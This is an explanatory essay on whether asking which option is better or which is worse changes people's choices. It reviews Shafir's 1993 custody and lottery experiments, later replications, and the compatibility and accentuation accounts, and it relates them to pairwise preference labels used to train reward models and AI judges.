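# Selecting the Better or Rejecting the Worse: How the Question Changes the Verdicts of Human Labelers and AI Judges

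## Selecting, rejecting and why the two should agree

Anyone comparing two options can ask which is better or which is worse. If the person is consistent, the answer to one question determines the answer to the other. Psychologists have studied whether people's answers agree in this way since the early 1990s. The question now also has practical importance because developers train and check AI systems using such comparisons, made by people or by other AI systems.

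Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale and gets two answers. Answer A is four paragraphs long. It explains that staling is mostly a change in the starch, whose molecules slowly crystallize again, so a loaf can go stale without drying out, and toasting can partly revive it. But it also recommends keeping bread in the refrigerator, which is a mistake because cold speeds up staling. Answer B is correct but uninteresting. It explains in two sentences that bread hardens as it ages, so it should be kept wrapped and eaten within a few days.

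A reader asked which answer is better might well pick A because of the explanation. If asked which is worse, the same reader might think of the refrigerator and pick A again. Each choice is easy to defend alone, but A cannot be both better and worse than B.

A question uses the *select frame* if it asks for the better, preferred or accepted option, and the *reject frame* if it asks for the worse, refused or discarded one. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) lists the wordings from the psychologist Eldar Shafir's 1993 experiments, which were the first to compare the two frames: award or deny custody of a child, prefer or cancel a vacation spot, take a course now or postpone it, and choose or give up a lottery.

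Some of these pairs are closer to equivalent than others. Denying custody to one parent awards it to the other only if exactly one parent must have it, and a student could postpone a course for reasons that have little to do with which course is better. "Better" and "worse" are exact opposites, because "A is better than B" means the same thing as "B is worse than A". "Which answer should we discard?" has a less exact counterpart, since a person who dislikes both answers might sensibly want to discard both.

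Answer A is an *enriched option*, with marked strengths and marked weaknesses, and Answer B is an *impoverished option*, whose features are all near average. These terms describe how widely an option's features vary. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) distinguishes this from how attractive the option is overall. In an example Ganzach takes from Shafir's materials, the enriched lottery offers a 60% chance to win $100 and a 40% chance to lose $5, while the impoverished one offers a 20% chance to win $50 and otherwise nothing. The first is worth $58 on average and the second $10, so the enriched option is also much more attractive. But an enriched option can also be the less attractive one. Most people would choose a plain chatbot answer over one with a brilliant paragraph and three invented citations.

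### Procedure invariance

The bread reader breaks *procedure invariance*, the principle that a preference should not depend on which of several equivalent methods someone uses to ask for it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* pairs this with *description invariance*, the principle that a preference should not depend on how someone describes the options. Utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, requires both. It represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number, with a larger number for the preferred option. If A comes out ahead under one method and B under another, no pair of numbers fits both results.

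Psychologists had reason to doubt the principle well before anyone tested it on selecting and rejecting. Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Players chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price to sell the other one.

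Circular preferences could also cause a reversal like this, even if procedure invariance held. Slovic reports that a later study with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that circular preferences accounted for 10% of the reversals and failures of procedure invariance for 90%. Economists who tried to discredit the finding kept reproducing it, though some eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, whereas the standard theory assumes they already have one.

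A mismatch between selecting and rejecting is more surprising than one between choosing a bet and pricing it. Selecting and rejecting both end with a person pointing at one of two options, and the questions may differ by a single word. Choosing a bet and pricing it are less alike, since pricing ends in a sum of money rather than a pick.

### The choose-plus-reject total

Someone who has just named A as the better answer is unlikely to name it as the worse one a minute later. Experimenters therefore usually split participants at random into two groups and ask each group only one of the questions. No participant can then contradict themselves, so the test has to use the groups' percentages.

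Say that a share *s* of the select group names A, and that everyone must name one of the two options. If procedure invariance holds, and the groups differ only by chance, then the same share *s* of the reject group prefers A. Those people name B as the worse option. The remaining 1 − *s* prefer B, and they name A. Adding the share that selects A to the share that rejects A gives

$$s + (1 - s) = 1$$

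or 100%. This sum is the *choose-plus-reject total*, and it comes to 100% whether people love A or hate it. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, measure their results against this baseline, and Ganzach calls the sum the standard test.

Now suppose that 60% of the select group names A as better and 55% of the reject group names A as worse. A's total is 115%. Since 55% of the reject group calls A worse, only 45% prefers it, compared with 60% of the select group. That 15-point difference is the amount by which A's total exceeds 100%. B's total is 85% (40% plus 45%), which adds no further evidence because the two totals always sum to 200% when everyone must answer.

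An option's selection and rejection rates can total more than 100% without a majority naming it under both questions. If 80% of people select A and 30% reject it, the total is 110%, but A is still the clear favorite under either question. Shafir and Cheek make this distinction when describing the 1993 results. The enriched options' totals exceeded 100%, but people named the enriched option more often than its rival under both questions only in some cases.

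In a small experiment, the total can also differ from 100% by chance. With 85 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, the standard error of the total is nearly 8 percentage points, so a total of 110% is weak evidence of a real departure from 100%.

If people may call the options a tie and a tenth of each group does, both totals fall to 90% although nobody has been inconsistent. Forcing an answer removes that problem, but the totals then depend on how undecided people choose. If they choose at random, the baseline stays at 100%. If the undecided tenth always names whichever option comes first, a form of *position bias*, the first option's total rises to 110% with no change in anyone's preferences. Showing each option first half the time cancels this out. With three or more options, the 100% baseline no longer applies, because naming the worst option doesn't determine which of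 the others is best.

### Gain-loss framing and yes-or-no questions

Psychologists call several effects "framing", and the best known differs from the effect of asking people to select or reject. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, an outbreak will kill 600 people unless officials act. One group reads that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads about the same programs, but is told that 400 people will die under A, while under B there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003), 28% of Princeton students chose Program B, the risky one, in the first version and 68% in the second.

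Both groups in that study were asked which program they preferred, but they read different descriptions of the same outcomes, so the result violates description invariance. A select-reject experiment keeps the descriptions identical and changes the question.

The difference matters when reading research on language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for framing by presenting the same information as one of two complementary percentages, much as a surgeon might quote an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure. The model then rates what it has read on a seven-point scale. Passing or failing this test doesn't determine whether a model's answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" will agree.

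Yes-or-no questions about a single item also cause confusion. A person who says yes to both "Is answer A good?" and "Is answer A bad?" looks a lot like the bread reader, but the cause may be quite different. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines *acquiescence*, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question asserts. This tendency can't affect a question that asks for one of two answers by name, because yes is not one of the choices.

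Judging a single answer also differs logically from comparing two. A judge can consistently answer no to both "Is it good?" and "Is it bad?" about a mediocre answer, but if two answers are unequal in quality, one must be the worse. Negative phrasing also causes problems. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* criticizes earlier tests that added "don't you agree" to their questions, because a "yes" to such a question does not always show agreement.

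### Comparisons as training data

Chatbot developers ask for comparisons because no program can check many of the qualities they want, such as which of two explanations is clearer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from people's judgments, Lambert points out that people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. A *pairwise comparison* makes use of this by putting two answers to the same prompt side by side and asking for a verdict. A *human labeler* is a person whom a developer or contractor pays to give such verdicts, or to rate answers one at a time.

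An *AI judge* is a language model that does the same work as a human labeler. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes judges that score outputs for training, moderate content and settle disagreements between AI agents. Judges can assess one answer at a time or compare two. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) uses both methods, scoring single answers from 0 to 10 and allowing ties in comparisons. Only the comparisons have a select frame and a reject frame in the sense used here.

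Labelers often give their verdicts on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers usually reduce to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert warns that "chosen" means only that the answer beat the alternative on the screen; both may be wrong. "Rejected" needs the same caution, because a labeler who was asked which response is better never rejected anything. Developers infer the rejection from a select-frame answer, and procedure invariance justifies that inference.

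From many such pairs developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, and they then use the scores to train the chatbot. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence*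 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on unseen comparisons, among other tests, and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The formula contains the two answers and, through the scores, the prompt. It has no term for the question that the labeler read. To apply it to the reject frame, one has to assume that naming A as worse is the same event as B beating A. The choose-plus-reject total for A is then

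$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big) = 1$$

for any scores whatever, because σ(*x*) and σ(−*x*) always add up to 1. No setting of the scores can produce a total of 115%.

A model that allowed for the wording would need a separate score difference for each frame. Writing *d*ₛ for A's lead over B when the question asks for the better answer, and *d*ᵣ for its lead when the question asks for the worse, A's total becomes

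$$1 + \sigma(d_s) - \sigma(d_r)$$

which equals 100% only if the two leads are the same. The standard model assumes that they are.

Textbooks acknowledge the simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that a single score determines preferences and that individual annotators have no effect, and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Lambert addresses wording more specifically in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, where he says that a reward model's single score also includes the influence of the comparison's framing on the labeler.

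## What experiments on people found

In his 1993 experiments, Shafir looked for pairs of options that people would rank differently when selecting than when rejecting. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, quote his later account of the method, in which he describes writing options that people preferred when choosing, then adding negative features so that people would reject them too.

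### Shafir's eight problems

Seven of Shafir's eight problems offered one enriched and one impoverished option, and the eighth offered one enriched and two impoverished options. Princeton undergraduates usually answered two or three of the problems each, in paper booklets that also contained unrelated questions. For each problem, a student read either the select frame or the reject frame, assigned at random.

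Later researchers have tested the custody problem most often. Participants imagine serving on a jury that must award one parent sole custody of an only child after a messy divorce. They read five facts about each parent. Parent A, the impoverished option, has average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a fairly stable social life. Parent B, the enriched option, has an above-average income and is very close to the child, but also has an extremely active social life, travels a lot for work and has minor health problems.

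When one group of students was asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose Parent B. When another group was asked which parent to deny custody, 55% chose Parent B. The two shares total 119%, instead of the 100% expected if the wording made no difference, so support for Parent B was 19 points lower in the second group. If the 170 students were split evenly between the groups, about 101 of them named Parent B, compared with an expected 85 or so. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

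Chandrashekar and colleagues tabulate the 1993 results for all eight problems. The percentages below are for the enriched option.

| Problem | Enriched option | Students | Selected it | Rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Parent B | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Vacation | Sunshine and gorgeous beaches, but cold water, wind and no nightlife | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115% |
| Course | Fascinating reading and a very good professor, but a heavy workload | 424 | 75% | 35% | 110% |
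| Lottery pair 1 | 80% chance to win $150, 20% chance to lose $10 | 279 | 75% | 50% | 125% |
| Lottery pair 2 | 60% chance to win $100, 40% chance to lose $5 | 278 | 77% | 40% | 117% |
| Ice cream | Excellent flavor, but high in cholesterol | 359 | 72% | 45% | 117% |
| Election | Good record in office, but brags of promiscuity and hides tax records | 398 | 21% | 92% | 113% |
| Three lotteries | 80% chance to win $150, 20% chance to lose $20 | 139 | 61% | 56% | 117% |

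The percentages of people selecting and rejecting the enriched option added up to more than 100% every time, by 10 to 25 points, but more than half of each group named it only in the custody and three-lottery problems. In the election problem, the enriched candidate lost in both groups, with 21% support in the select group and 8% in the reject group.

In the three-lottery problem, students in the reject group gave up two lotteries, one at a time. The remaining lottery counts as their favorite, so the 100% baseline still applies to the share who gave up the enriched one.

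Shafir explained these results by *compatibility*, the hypothesis that strengths weigh more when people select and weaknesses weigh more when they reject.

### Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published findings with thousands of participants in several countries. It included the first published replication, which was much larger but covered only the custody problem. In that replication, 7,901 people judged the custody case. The enriched parent was chosen by 45.5% of those awarding custody and 47.6% of those denying it. The two percentages add up to 93%.

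That is a small but clear departure from 100% in the opposite direction. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.09. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, and the original result was 0.35. This time more than half of each group named the average parent, so the duller option was both selected and rejected more often. Ganzach notes that only three of the project's 28 replications found an effect opposite to the original, and that this one was the largest of the three.

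Shafir objected that the project had tested only one problem out of eight, that the parents' features might have changed in meaning since 1993, and that the researchers had always shown the parents in the same order. The order could matter more than it seems. If the average parent always came first, as in the original text, position bias in just 7% of participants would account for the whole reversal, though it would not explain why the 119% had disappeared.

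### All eight problems again

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their replication before they knew about *Many Labs 2*. It meets two of Shafir's three objections, because they used all eight problems and varied the order of the options. They kept Shafir's wording and registered their plan in advance. Their 1,026 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant answered all eight problems, 514 in the select frame and 512 in the reject frame.

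| Problem | Selected enriched option | Rejected enriched option | Total | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% | No clear effect |
| Vacation | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8% | No clear effect |
| Course | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1% | No clear effect |
| Lottery pair 1 | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0% | Like 1993 |
| Lottery pair 2 | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6% | Like 1993 |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3% | No clear effect |
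| Election | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2% | Opposite to 1993 |
| Three lotteries | 68.1% | 21.8% | 89.9% | Opposite to 1993 |

Two of the eight problems matched the original 1993 result, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no clear effect. The average *d* across all eight was −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.03, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 in the 1993 data, depending on the test.

With about 500 people in each group, a total has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The custody result therefore rules out a total near 119%, but not one of 105%. It also differs from the 93% in *Many Labs 2* by more than chance would usually produce. Varying the order of the parents may explain this difference, but the participants were also different.

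The average is close to zero partly because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the election problem, 9.3% of the select group preferred the enriched candidate, compared with 29.1% of the reject group. This gap of about 20 points is slightly larger than the one in Shafir's custody problem but runs the other way.

The reported reversal for the three lotteries, however, depends on how the replicators counted rejections. Each person in the reject group rejected two lotteries, so 512 people made 1,024 rejections. The 21.8% in the table is the enriched lottery's share of those rejections. A lottery that everyone rejected would have only a 50% share, so the 56% from 1993 must be a share of people.

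Counted by person, about 44% of the reject group gave up the enriched lottery. The lottery's total is then about 112%, which is clearly above 100% and in the same direction as in 1993. The published test statistics also fit a count of 1,024 rejections rather than 512 people. With this correction, three problems match the original result, one reverses it and four remain unclear. The average effect rises only slightly, from −0.01 to about 0.05.

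Ganzach pointed out that the two problems Chandrashekar and colleagues counted as successes both involve lotteries, whose meaning depends less on culture than that of nightlife, cholesterol or bragging about promiscuity. The correction makes the pattern clearer, since all three lottery problems replicated and none of the other five did. This fits Shafir's suspicion that some of his materials had become dated. But the enriched lotteries were also far more valuable than the alternatives, so a difference in attractiveness could explain the pattern too.

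After each decision, participants also rated every option from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The question hardly affected these ratings. In *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues report that the enriched lottery in the second pair averaged 3.48 in the select group and 3.39 in the reject group. Its rival averaged 2.75 and 2.63, so the enriched lottery was ahead by about three quarters of a point in both groups. Yet 85% of the select group preferred it, compared with only 67% of the reject group.

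The replication departed from the original procedure. Its participants were older and more varied than Princeton students, and they answered eight similar problems in a row. Chandrashekar and colleagues accept that such changes might matter but doubt that they explain the results. They think the results fit *accentuation*, the hypothesis that differences between options count for more when people select than when they reject.

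### Had the materials aged?

Shafir and Cheek's reply focuses on the custody problem. They accept that the original version no longer works, and report that they also failed to get the 1993 result when they ran it in 2021. They argue that using the original wording is no longer enough to replicate the experiment.

Shafir and Cheek illustrate this with a 1999 study by Julie Downs and Shafir, which gave people pairs of public figures and asked which one an adjective described better. Americans knew Ronald Reagan better than John Major, the former British prime minister. About 61% said Reagan was the more confident, and 71% said he was the more insecure, for a total of 132%. They expect the same effect today, but only with people who are famous now. The comparison is helpful, although "confident" and "insecure" are looser opposites than "better" and "worse", since one person can easily be both.

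To find out how people now see the parents, researchers asked 172 online participants to rate each feature from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). Parent A's features were supposed to be neutral, but average working hours scored 2.03, reasonable rapport with the child 2.42 and a relatively stable social life 2.62. Parent B's close relationship with the child scored 4.24 and minor health problems scored −0.19. Shafir and Cheek describe the health problems as clearly negative in the original pilot test. Opinions can also change within a few years. Frequent work travel was rated neutral in late 2017 and negative again in 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic.

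A rough calculation from these ratings supports their argument. Parent A's five scores add up to about 10, with none below zero. Parent B's strengths add up to about 7 and the weaknesses to about −2.5. Giving strengths more weight when selecting would help Parent A more than Parent B, and giving weaknesses more weight when rejecting would hurt only Parent B. Both changes would extend Parent A's lead by similar amounts, so compatibility no longer predicts a total far from 100%. People surely do more than add up scores, but the replications' totals of 93% and 102% are roughly what this simple model predicts.

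Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions and preregistered both experiments. In the first, they described both parents using features chosen for their ratings. Parent A isn't great at telling jokes, sometimes has trouble sleeping and didn't finish college, among other near-neutral facts. Parent B has a good income, light working hours and a fairly close relationship with the child, but drinks almost every night and is lax about household rules. Among the 552 participants, 71% of those awarding custody chose Parent B to receive it, and 57% of those denying custody chose Parent B to be denied it, for a total of 128%.

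The second version kept the original Parent B but gave Parent A occasional travel, a relaxed attitude to household rules and an occasional drink with friends in place of the working hours, the rapport with the child and the stable social life. With 564 participants, 67% awarded custody to Parent B and 52% denied it, for a total of 119%, the same as in 1993.

Sampling error can't plausibly explain either result, because the first total is more than six standard errors above 100% and the second is more than four. In both versions, most people named Parent B whichever question they read, which is a stronger result than a total above 100%. Changing only three facts about the duller parent was enough to restore the effect in the second version.

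### The replicators' rejoinder

Chandrashekar and Feldman welcome the new experiments but dispute what they establish. Their simplest objection is that Shafir and Cheek published new versions of only one of the eight problems, the custody case. That doesn't show whether new features would also produce the effect in the course, ice cream or election problems. Shafir and Cheek mention a revised vacation problem in other work, but Chandrashekar and Feldman complain that the pair have not shared enough detail for anyone to evaluate or build on those additional studies.

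The claim that the features have changed also lacks a baseline, an objection raised in the rejoinder ("Changed how and from what?"). Shafir and Cheek concede that the original ratings, collected on paper, no longer exist. The 1993 article reported only a check in which 26 people compared the options in each problem, and at least 85% of them said that the enriched option gave more reasons both for and against it. That check supports describing the options as enriched and impoverished, but it doesn't show whether people once regarded average working hours as neutral.

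This objection weakens the historical claim more than the practical one. Whatever people thought in 1993, the recent ratings show that Parent A now has several attractive features and no unattractive ones. The replicators' own data are consistent with this, since their participants gave Parent A an average of about 3.5 out of 5, between "slightly good" and "good", and rated Parent B almost exactly the same.

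Chandrashekar and Feldman also object that Shafir and Cheek did not register in advance how they would choose features, or how neutral or negative a feature had to be. In the first new version, for example, Parent A's features all scored within 0.55 of zero, but the article doesn't explain why 0.55 was the right limit. The two results are less affected by this, because the feature ratings came from separate surveys and the experiments had registered plans. But anyone who wants to write a ninth problem needs a rule fixed beforehand. Without one, a researcher can always blame a failed test on badly chosen features, and no result could count against the hypothesis.

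The rejoinder's other argument is that old materials often still work well. The replicators' group has repeated more than 120 classic studies, usually with few changes, and reports a success rate above 60%. One of them was a 1997 study by Shafir and two colleagues on the "money illusion", people's tendency to think about sums of money without allowing for inflation. The sums were decades out of date, yet three of the four effects matched the original and the fourth was stronger. This record is a good reason not to assume that an experiment stops working because it is old, but it can't show that the custody problem still works, and the feature ratings suggest that it doesn't.

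The two sides also disagree about whether replicators should work with the original researchers. Shafir and Cheek recommend it in many cases. Chandrashekar and Feldman would rather have researchers publish everything an independent team needs to replicate a study. They cite a project that revised ten replications in response to the original researchers' concerns and found that the effects hardly changed.

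### What can be concluded

FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one mixed result. This scorecard fairly summarizes the attempts to reproduce Shafir's findings as published, but it is a poor guide to whether selecting and rejecting agree. Procedure invariance requires a total of 100%, so a total of 80% violates it just as 120% does. By that standard, *Many Labs 2* found a small violation (unless position bias caused it), Chandrashekar and colleagues found clear violations in four of eight problems, and Shafir and Cheek found large violations in both of their problems.

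The effect exists in the sense that people's answers when selecting and when rejecting are sometimes inconsistent by far more than chance would explain. The lottery results are especially useful evidence because a team with no stake in the original finding obtained them using Shafir's own wording. Where enriched options do receive more than their share of selections and rejections combined, the excess has usually been between 10 and 28 percentage points.

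The evidence doesn't support a general rule that enriched options are both selected and rejected too often. The same Parent B has had totals of 119%, 93%, 102% and 119% again, depending on the participants, the decade and the description of the other parent. The enriched candidate's total fell from 113% to 80% with no change in the wording. Changing attitudes alone can't easily explain this drop. If people had come to dislike the candidate more, fewer would have selected him and more would have rejected him, but both percentages fell. More frequent mistakes when rejecting could produce this result.

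All of these experiments also used hypothetical decisions. The child in the custody questions was fictional, and the lottery questions asked people to imagine they had been invited to play. The results show how people answer written comparisons, which is close to what a human labeler does, but they are weaker evidence about decisions with consequences.

The atlas lists no independent replication of Shafir and Cheek's new custody problems. For a convincing replication, researchers would have to set the rating limits first, apply them to several unrelated topics and predict each total before collecting any answers. At present, someone who writes a new pair of options can't reliably predict whether the enriched option's total will be above or below 100%.

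## How the question changes which reasons count

Compatibility and accentuation each partly explain the totals from the custody, election and lottery problems, which otherwise look haphazard. The two hypotheses make the same predictions for most of Shafir's problems, which is one reason three decades of experiments haven't settled which is right.

### A shift in the weights

Compatibility is easiest to understand as a scoring rule. Suppose a reader gives an answer points for its strengths and subtracts points for its weaknesses:

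$$V = a \times \text{strengths} - b \times \text{weaknesses}$$

The weights *a* and *b* determine how much each kind of point matters. A consistent reader uses the same weights for both questions. Under compatibility, *a* is larger when the reader selects and *b* is larger when the reader rejects.

In the stale bread example, suppose Answer A, with the good explanation and the mistake about the refrigerator, has 8 points of strengths and 6 of weaknesses, while the plain Answer B has 3 and 1. If both weights are 1, the answers tie at 2 points each. Now suppose selecting raises the weight on strengths to 1.2 and lowers the weight on weaknesses to 0.8, and rejecting does the reverse.

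| | Strengths | Weaknesses | Value with equal weights | Value when selecting | Value when rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (enriched) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Answer B (impoverished) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Answer A leads by 2 points when the reader selects and trails by 2 when the reader rejects, so the reader both selects it as the better answer and rejects it as the worse one. These numbers are invented, and a much smaller shift would match real results. If the probability of a choice is a logistic function of the lead, as in reward models, weights of 1.04 and 0.96 are enough to make the share of people who select Answer A and the share who reject it add up to about 120%. In Shafir's custody problem, the two shares added up to 119%.

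Answer A has 5 more points of strengths than Answer B and 5 more of weaknesses, so its lead is 5*a* − 5*b*. Raising *a* or lowering *b* helps it. The same is true of any option that has more of both, even one that is clearly worse overall. If a second mistake brought Answer A's weaknesses to 9 points, it would trail by 0.4 when the reader selects and by 5.6 when the reader rejects, but its total would still exceed 100%.

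As Chandrashekar and colleagues explain Shafir's idea, the weights shift because people look for positive reasons to justify choosing something and negative reasons to justify rejecting it. Shafir and Cheek connect this to the more general principle that information has more influence when it matches the kind of response a person has to make. Neither version specifies how far the weights should shift. Chandrashekar and colleagues complain that nobody has specified how much the effect depends on people's need to justify themselves, which makes it hard to tell when a failed experiment counts against the hypothesis.

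### Magnified differences

In 1995, two years after Shafir's article, Yoav Ganzach reported the opposite result, that people preferred the enriched option more often when rejecting than when selecting. In 1997, Wedell proposed a way to reconcile the two sets of results. According to Ganzach, Wedell noticed that the enriched options in Shafir's problems were more attractive overall than their alternatives, while those in the 1995 experiments were less attractive. Wedell measured attractiveness by averaging an option's support across the two frames.

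Wedell hypothesized that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when they choose. This widens the lead of whichever option is already ahead. Shafir's hypothesis also appeals to justification, but there it directs people to a different kind of reason under each question, whereas in Wedell's it strengthens every reason, mainly when people choose.

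If the weights on strengths and weaknesses stay the same but selecting doubles the gap between the options, an enriched option that leads by 1 point when people reject leads by 2 when they select. The logistic function gives it 73% support when people reject and 88% when they select, so 27% reject it and 88% select it, for a total of 115%. If it trails by the same amounts instead, 73% reject it and 12% select it, for a total of 85%. The same rule therefore produces a result like Shafir's when the enriched option leads and like Ganzach's when it trails.

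Accentuation doesn't require enriched options, so if one of two bland options is slightly better, its total should also exceed 100%. Ganzach recommends testing this with pairs that differ in attractiveness but have equally varied features.

It also can't explain the bread reader. Strengthening a preference never changes which answer is preferred, so someone whose preferences are merely stronger when selecting would never name the same answer as both better and worse. In the example above, the answers tie, so there is no preference to strengthen.

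### When the enriched option is the worse one

The two hypotheses make the following predictions about an enriched option's total.

| Compared with its rival, the enriched option is | Compatibility | Accentuation |
|---|---|---|
| More attractive | Above 100% | Above 100% |
| Equally attractive | Above 100% | 100% |
| Less attractive | Above 100% | Below 100% |

The last row is the clearest test, because the predictions lie on opposite sides of 100%. Ganzach argues that Shafir's materials are unsuitable for this test because the enriched option was the more attractive one in each problem. That is true of most of the problems, but not of the election problem.

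In 1993, the enriched candidate had 21% support in the select group and 8% in the reject group, where the other 92% rejected it. By Wedell's measure, the candidate's attractiveness was about 15%, so accentuation predicts that the selection and rejection rates will total less than 100%. They totaled 113%, which favors compatibility. With 398 students, a 13-point difference in support would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

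In the 2021 replication, the candidate was again unpopular, but the shares who selected him (9.3%) and rejected him (70.9%) added up to only 80.2%. Accentuation correctly predicts this direction, and compatibility doesn't. This result is even less likely to be due to chance.

A theory that includes only one of the two effects therefore gets one of these results wrong. Ganzach suggests treating them as separate processes that can operate together, with compatibility depending on how varied an option's features are and accentuation on how attractive it is. To combine them, let *D* be the enriched option's lead when strengths and weaknesses have equal weight, let *c* be the push it gets from compatibility, and let *k* be the factor by which selecting magnifies a lead. Its leads when selecting and rejecting are then

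$$d_s = k(D + c), \qquad d_r = D - c$$

If *k* is 2, the total exceeds 100% unless the enriched option trails by more than 3*c*. The option's variety would therefore still push the total above 100% if the option were mildly unattractive, but not if it were very unattractive.

Even this combined model can't explain both election results with the same *c* and *k*. The candidate was somewhat less popular in 1993 than in 2021, so the total should have been lower in 1993, but it was 33 points higher. Either compatibility was stronger among the Princeton students or accentuation was stronger among the online workers. Ganzach favors an explanation of this sort, arguing that the online workers probably put less effort into the harder task of rejecting.

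### Does accentuation explain the record better?

Ganzach concludes that accentuation explains the evidence better than compatibility does. In Ganzach's view, both hypotheses explain the 1993 results equally well, but only accentuation explains the results of the 1995 experiments, *Many Labs 2*, the 2021 replication, a 2017 study by Chen and Proctor, and a 2019 study of food choices by Reijnen and colleagues.

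The 2021 replication is the best evidence for this view. Across its seven two-option problems, support for the enriched option ranged from 9% to 85% in the select group, but only from 29% to 69% in the reject group. Preferences were closer to an even split when people rejected, as accentuation predicts. Accentuation also correctly predicts the direction of the difference between the groups in six of the seven problems, compared with four for compatibility, although four of the seven differences were small enough to be due to chance.

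Chandrashekar and colleagues tested this more formally using the ratings that participants gave each option after deciding. In their statistical model, each extra point of advantage in the ratings multiplied the odds of preferring the enriched option by about 2.7 in the select group and 1.6 in the reject group. In terms of the scoring rule, a lead counted roughly twice as much when people selected as when they rejected. Because participants rated the options after deciding, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. But the ratings were very similar in the two groups, so such adjustments can't easily explain the difference.

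Shafir and Cheek object that the replication's outdated materials make its theoretical conclusions hard to interpret. This is a good objection to using the replication as evidence against compatibility, because that use requires a rival option with neutral features. The objection is weaker against using the replication as evidence for accentuation, which requires only that some enriched options be more attractive than their rivals and others less so. The 2021 options varied widely in relative attractiveness, regardless of what their features had meant to students in 1993.

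The 1993 results, however, don't fit accentuation as well as Ganzach suggests. Support for the enriched option in the two-option problems ranged from 21% to 77% when students selected and from 8% to 65% when they rejected. The spread was about the same, but support was 10 to 25 points lower in the reject group for every problem. Compatibility predicts this general drop, whereas accentuation predicts a narrower range, with the unpopular candidate gaining support in the reject group. Shafir wrote these problems to produce the effect, though, so they can't show how often compatibility outweighs accentuation in ordinary comparisons.

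*Many Labs 2* fits neither hypothesis well. The average parent had 54.5% support when people awarded custody but 47.6% when they denied it, so the other parent led when the question was whom to deny. Magnifying a lead can't reverse it for any one person. It could reverse the result for a group, but only if many people slightly preferred the average parent and a minority strongly preferred the other. Position bias is at least as simple an explanation.

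Ganzach's commentary doesn't discuss the new custody problems that Shafir and Cheek published a few months before it was submitted. In the first, 71% chose the enriched parent when asked whom to award custody, and 57% chose the same parent when asked whom to deny it. If accentuation were the only effect, people should still favor that parent when rejecting, though by a smaller margin, so fewer than half should deny that parent custody. The 57% is a little over two standard errors above an even split, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

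Lopsided opinion could in principle produce this reversal too. According to a rough calculation with the logistic function, selecting would have to magnify differences about tenfold, and a quarter of participants would have to be strongly opposed to the enriched parent. The ratings from 2021 suggest that it magnifies them about twofold, so something besides accentuation probably contributed. Compatibility is the obvious candidate, because Shafir and Cheek chose the features to produce it.

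Accentuation is therefore the better explanation of the 2021 replication and of the conflict between Shafir's and Ganzach's early results, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. Shafir and Cheek now think that compatibility, accentuation and simple response errors all contribute. Ganzach doesn't dismiss compatibility either, which has clear effects in other kinds of decisions. A 1995 study by Ganzach and Schul even found it when it compared accepting with rejecting, although the participants made judgments rather than choices. Ganzach recommends a preregistered experiment with enriched options that are less attractive than their rivals. Ganzach's own 1995 experiments had such options, but he didn't design them to decide between the two hypotheses.

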